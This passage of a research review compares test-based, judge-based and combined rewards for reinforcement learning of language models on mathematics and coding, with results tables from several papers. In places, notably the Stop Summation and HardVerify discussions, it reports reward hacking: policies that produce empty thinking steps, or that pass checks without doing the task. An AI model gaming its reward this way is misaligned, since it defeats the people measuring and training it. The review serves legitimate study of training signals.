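|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, both kinds | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 37.6 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B, both kinds | 35.4 | 35.6 | 40.2 |

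HERO beat both the checker alone and the reward model alone in every row, by 1.7 to 5.6 points over the better of the two. On the hard-to-check problems, training with the checker alone left Qwen slightly worse than before training. The paper averages over eight seeds, but these appear to be seeds for sampling test answers, not repeated training runs. Qwen's reward-model results for the second and third sets are identical on all four benchmarks, so one row may be a copying error.

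Two other benchmarks contain problems whose answers a program cannot check reliably. After training on problems that are easy to check, Qwen averaged 66.3 on these benchmarks with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 judged each answer against a reference. GPT-4o has accepted more answers when they had a heavily structured layout, so part of HERO's gain could come from presentation. But the policy trained on the reward model alone scored lowest, so training on one model's scores was not enough to get high scores from another.

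HERO also scored lower than the reward model or the checker in some individual comparisons. On HardVerify-Math, one of these two benchmarks, OctoThinker trained on the easy problems scored 28.4 with HERO, 29.6 with the reward model and 31.6 with the checker. The gap between HERO and the checker is 8 of the 250 problems. Qwen trained on the hard problems scored effectively the same with HERO (59.0) and the reward model (59.2).

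### The same two signals, added together

Tao and colleagues simply added a second signal to the first, and it did not help much. They trained Qwen on the easy problems with three weighted sums of the two signals.

| Reward | Checkable benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, checker's weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, checker's weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
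| Sum, checker's weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum of the two signals beat the checker alone by only 0.4 points on both measures. The sum that gave the checker the most weight did worse than either signal alone on the checkable benchmarks. In this experiment, how the signals were combined mattered more than whether a second signal was added.

Most of HERO's gain on the checkable benchmarks came from its stratified scaling. Without the extra weight on prompts where the judge's scores vary widely, HERO still scored 60.8 on those benchmarks and 69.4 on HardVerify-Math. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference, with scores of 62.8 and 71.4 respectively.

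Addition may not be the problem, though. The reward model's raw scores could exceed 30, and the paper doesn't say whether the sums used rescaled scores. A judge whose scores run from 0 to 1 offers a fairer test of addition.

### Coding agents that repair real software

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge, also called SWE-RM, for coding agents. An agent receives a report of a fault in a software project, reads files and runs commands over many turns, then submits a change to the code. The tests check whether that change fixes the fault. The judge reads the record of the agent's work and the final change. Its score S is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the agent solved the problem.

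The combined reward is

- 1 + S if the change passes the tests
- −0.5 + S if the agent does not finish
- S if the agent finishes but the change fails

A passing change therefore earns at least as much as a failing one, although a difference in judge scores can almost close the gap. A pass with a judge score of 0.2 earns 1.2, and a failure with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9. For finished attempts, this reward is twice the weighted sum with w = 0.5. The doubling has no effect because the training algorithm, like GRPO, divides by the group's standard deviation. The rule produced a clear gain here, although it barely helped in mathematics.

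The policy was a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B already trained to work as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, it solved 54.8% after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests alone. For the judge alone, Shum and colleagues give only a training curve on this benchmark, which rose quickly at first but levelled off below the curve for the combined reward. They report results for all three rewards on four other benchmarks.

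| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| A poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The mix beat either signal alone on all four, by 1.2 to 2.7 points. This consistency is stronger evidence than the 3-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, which amounts to 15 tasks with one attempt at each.

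OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified, withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 and said that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. That is far more than the 15 tasks that separate the two rewards. Both policies started from the same model, so earlier exposure to the problems cannot easily explain the difference, but faulty tests make it harder to interpret.

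### Two judges that select equally well

Before building SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues compared two earlier judges in the usual way, by having each pick the best of several attempts at a task. The two gave nearly the same improvement, 4.7% and 4.5%. But when each served as the reward in training, performance improved smoothly with the first judge and collapsed with the second.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score in the group. In this made-up example, two judges grade the same four attempts, two correct and two wrong.

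| | Correct, first | Correct, second | Wrong, first | Wrong, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Judge 1, advantage | +1.27 | +0.67 | −0.82 | −1.12 |
| Judge 2, score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Judge 2, advantage | +0.93 | −1.67 | +0.56 | +0.19 |

Both judges would select the same correct attempt. But training on the second judge's scores makes both wrong attempts more likely and the other correct attempt much less likely.

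AUC measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first judge in the example has an AUC of 1, and the second has 0.5 because it puts two of the four correct–wrong pairs in the wrong order. The AUCs of the two real judges differed by 0.095.

The real judges also differed in calibration, which is how well scores match the frequency of success. If a well-calibrated judge gives 100 attempts a score of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. Shum and colleagues sort attempts into ten bands by score and calculate

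calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the band) × |share correct − average score|

where the sum runs over the bands. By this measure, the first judge was three times better calibrated than the second.

The comparison cannot show which difference caused the collapse, because the two judges had also learned from different data. The first learned from attempts by several models on several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure, and the second from a single collection with four failures for every success. Calibration may matter less than AUC when the judge supplies the whole reward, because subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any uniform shifting or stretching of scores within the group. Calibration matters more in a mix, where the size of the judge's scores determines how much they count relative to the test result.

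A high AUC can also mislead. Shum and colleagues calculate it by pooling all attempts at all 500 tasks, so a judge could do well by recognising easy tasks even if it could not rank two attempts at the same task, which is the ability training depends on. SWE-RM had an AUC of only about 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by two Qwen coding models, meaning it put roughly 22% of pairs in the wrong order, yet it trained a policy about as well as the tests did.

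No run combined the poorly calibrated judge with tests, so it is unknown whether tests would have prevented the judge's failure or the judge would have spoiled a sound test reward.

### When more signals make the policy worse

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) added up to four rewards to unit tests for code. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which generate a program by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. One added reward checks whether code can be extracted from the output, and another checks whether its syntax is valid. A third uses Pylint, a tool that looks for likely faults and poor style without running the code. The fourth measures similarity to a reference solution. All four are computed by programs rather than judges, so the results concern the effect of adding a second signal in general.

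| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format alone | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Pylint alone | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Tests and format | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format, grammar | 53.0 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, grammar, Pylint | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
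| Tests and all four | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, every mixture lowered DiffuCoder's score, while most raised Dream-Coder's. For DiffuCoder, combining tests with the format check scored lower than using either alone on both benchmarks in the table. For Dream-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the combination scored higher than either alone, but the format check alone produced most of the gain.

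Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra rewards help when test results provide almost no signal and interfere when the tests are already informative. They also warn that easy rewards can dominate the total. In their training curves, the format and grammar rewards quickly approached their maximum while the test reward stayed low. But once every answer in a group earns the format reward, it raises all the scores equally and has no effect on the update. Dominance could therefore explain harm early in training, or harm from the occasional answer that fails the format check, but not interference throughout training.

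The measurements are also fragile. Each policy had one training run per reward, and a problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed. That rule favours policies that write similar programs each time. Suppose a policy solves a problem 70% of the time. If its attempts are independent, all three pass 34% of the time, but if the three programs are always identical, all three pass 70% of the time. A reward that makes the output less varied can therefore raise the score without making the policy better at programming, which might explain how a format check alone outperformed tests on HumanEval.

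The results above come from training on hard problems, but the difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When training used medium-difficulty problems, a mixture gave the best LiveCodeBench score of any reward, 16.2.

### A denser signal or a corrected mistake

A judge can add to tests in two ways. It can grade answers that have the same test result, which gives the policy something to learn from when a whole group ties. It can also correct the tests by lowering the reward for an answer that passes without doing the task, or raising it for a good answer that fails.

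Only the second corresponds to the economists' mechanism. In Baker and colleagues' model, the worker knows how effort affects the chance of a bonus, so a rare bonus can motivate as well as a frequent one. A 1% chance of $1,000 is worth the same to that worker as a 10% chance of $100. A policy, however, learns only from differences among the answers it samples. If passes are rare, most groups of answers contain none, and the policy learns nothing from the tests in those groups, however large the reward for passing.

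A denser signal can also point in the wrong direction. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward for passing every test with a reward for the share of tests passed, and examines density and direction separately. On the three tests for the median task, a program that prints the first number in the list passes two, because the median of 7 9 8 1 5 happens to be 7. A program that computes the median correctly but prints 2.0 instead of 2 passes none. Rewarding the share of tests passed therefore gives the program that prints the first number a higher score than the one that computes the median.

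*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, gives advice that fits this division. It recommends using scores for similarity or intermediate steps only to make a sparse test reward denser. It also recommends using preference scores for secondary goals, such as the quality of the reasoning, and, if possible, counting them only when the code is correct.

### What the ablations reveal about the cause

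Most of HERO's gain seems to come from the denser signal. In one variant, Tao and colleagues had the reward model grade only the failing answers and gave every passing answer the same reward. Accuracy on the checkable benchmarks was 61.4, compared with 59.4 when the reward model apparently graded only the passing answers, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. If that reading is right, grading only the failing answers gains 3.1 points over the checker alone and grading only the passing answers gains 1.1, compared with 3.7 for the full method. The policy in this ablation was trained on the easy-to-check problems, so few of the failing answers should have been correct ones that the checker rejected for their format.

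For the hard-to-check problems, another of their comparisons is evidence of correction. They replaced the checker with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model prompted to judge answers right or wrong. This judge accepts more answer formats but still gives only two possible rewards. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the checkable benchmarks.

| Training problems | Checker | Right-or-wrong judge | HERO |
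|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 | 55.6 | 56.8 |

On the easy problems, the more flexible judge brought no gain, so HERO's advantage must come from something else. On the hard problems, the judge's simple verdicts recovered 8.2 points of HERO's 9.4-point lead over the checker. Most of the benefit there could therefore come from crediting correct answers that the checker rejected. Crediting them also leaves fewer groups in which every answer fails, so the effect of correcting the checker overlaps with the effect of providing more signal, but the checker's mistakes caused the shortage of signal.

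Using the judge only when the checker gives no useful signal is a cleaner way to test the benefit of denser scoring. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this with a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a solution. It uses only the checker when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and only the judge when every answer is wrong. Before training, the two models tested got every answer wrong on 42% to 46% of prompts in the MATH collection. One pass through the training data with the checker alone reduced this only to 39% to 40%. On the harder DAPO problems, the share stayed above 77%.

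With this rule, Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The judge's scores could not override the checker's in any group where the checker found a difference, so nearly all of this gain must come from groups that would otherwise have given the policy no training signal. Part of it may come from scoring individual steps instead of whole solutions.

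The method risks favoring longer solutions because each step receives the sum of its own score and all later ones. If every step scores 0.8, the first step of a ten-step solution receives 8 and the first step of a five-step solution receives 4, although neither solution is better.

### When the tests correct the judge

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a process reward model scored each step, and training collapsed almost at once when a step's score was added to the scores of all later steps. If three steps of preliminary thinking score 0.8 each and the wrong solution that follows scores −0.9, the first step's total is 1.5, so training encourages it despite the failure. The policy learned to produce thinking steps and never solve the problem. The researchers instead gave each step the lowest score from that step onward, which in this example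 is −0.9.

With that change, the judge alone matched the accuracy of verifiable rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Adding just 10% verifiable rewards reduced reward hacking further and produced the paper's best policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. Here the tests corrected the judge, which reverses the roles in the workplace model, but in both cases two measures with different flaws can limit each other. SWE-RM's training curve fits this too, since training with the judge alone improved quickly at first but finished weaker.

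Cheng and colleagues traced some sudden training collapses to errors in the tests, where the verifier had marked long, highly repetitive answers as correct. A few such errors could ruin training within five updates.

A judge alone can train a policy as well as tests can, or better. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on its reward model beat one trained on test results by 1.55 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 4.23 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained by a judge that reasoned about each step of a mathematics solution reached 41.13%, compared with 38% for one trained on ground-truth answers. Scoring each step helped only when the judge was accurate enough. With a judge that scored steps without reasoning, the policy reached 34.0%, hardly better than the 33.53% from a judge that scored the final outcome.

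The evidence leans towards SWE-RM helping more by providing a denser signal than by correcting unreliable tests. Shum and colleagues give both sparse and unreliable tests as reasons to add a judge, but they trained theirs on attempts labelled by tests. The judge could learn to smooth over accidental errors in individual tests, but it would tend to inherit systematic ones. The benchmarks also use tests to decide which attempts succeed, so good work that tests reject would add little to a policy's score.

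The evidence of correction is clearer on tasks where the policy can pass the tests without doing the work. For example, a judge restored usefulness in the instruction-following experiments, and Damani and colleagues used a discriminator to keep code repairs small. In such cases, the benefit often appears in something the tests do not measure, and the test score may stay level or fall.

The table lists the comparisons that include all three rewards. "Second signal" means a judge, except in the rows for Ouyang and colleagues, where it means the format check. The figures for Shum and colleagues are averages over the four benchmarks for which they report every result.

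| Study and setting | Tests alone | Second signal alone | Both | Reason the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | Denser signal |
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 | Mostly correction of false rejects |
| Shum and colleagues, coding agents | 25.5 | 25.9 | 27.7 | Probably denser signal |
| Agrawal and colleagues, mathematics | Baseline | Baseline | Gains of about 20% and 12% | Denser signal |
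| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics | Similar to the judge | Similar to tests, in fewer steps | 53.3, their best | Tests correct the judge |
| Damani and colleagues, code repair | Accurate, but large edits | Small edits, no gain in accuracy | Accurate, with small edits | Correction of what tests miss |
| Ouyang and colleagues, DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | 14.9 | 14.0 | 8.9 | Neither: the mix does harm |
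| Ouyang and colleagues, Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 3.6 | 8.1 | 8.7 | Denser signal, mostly from the format check |
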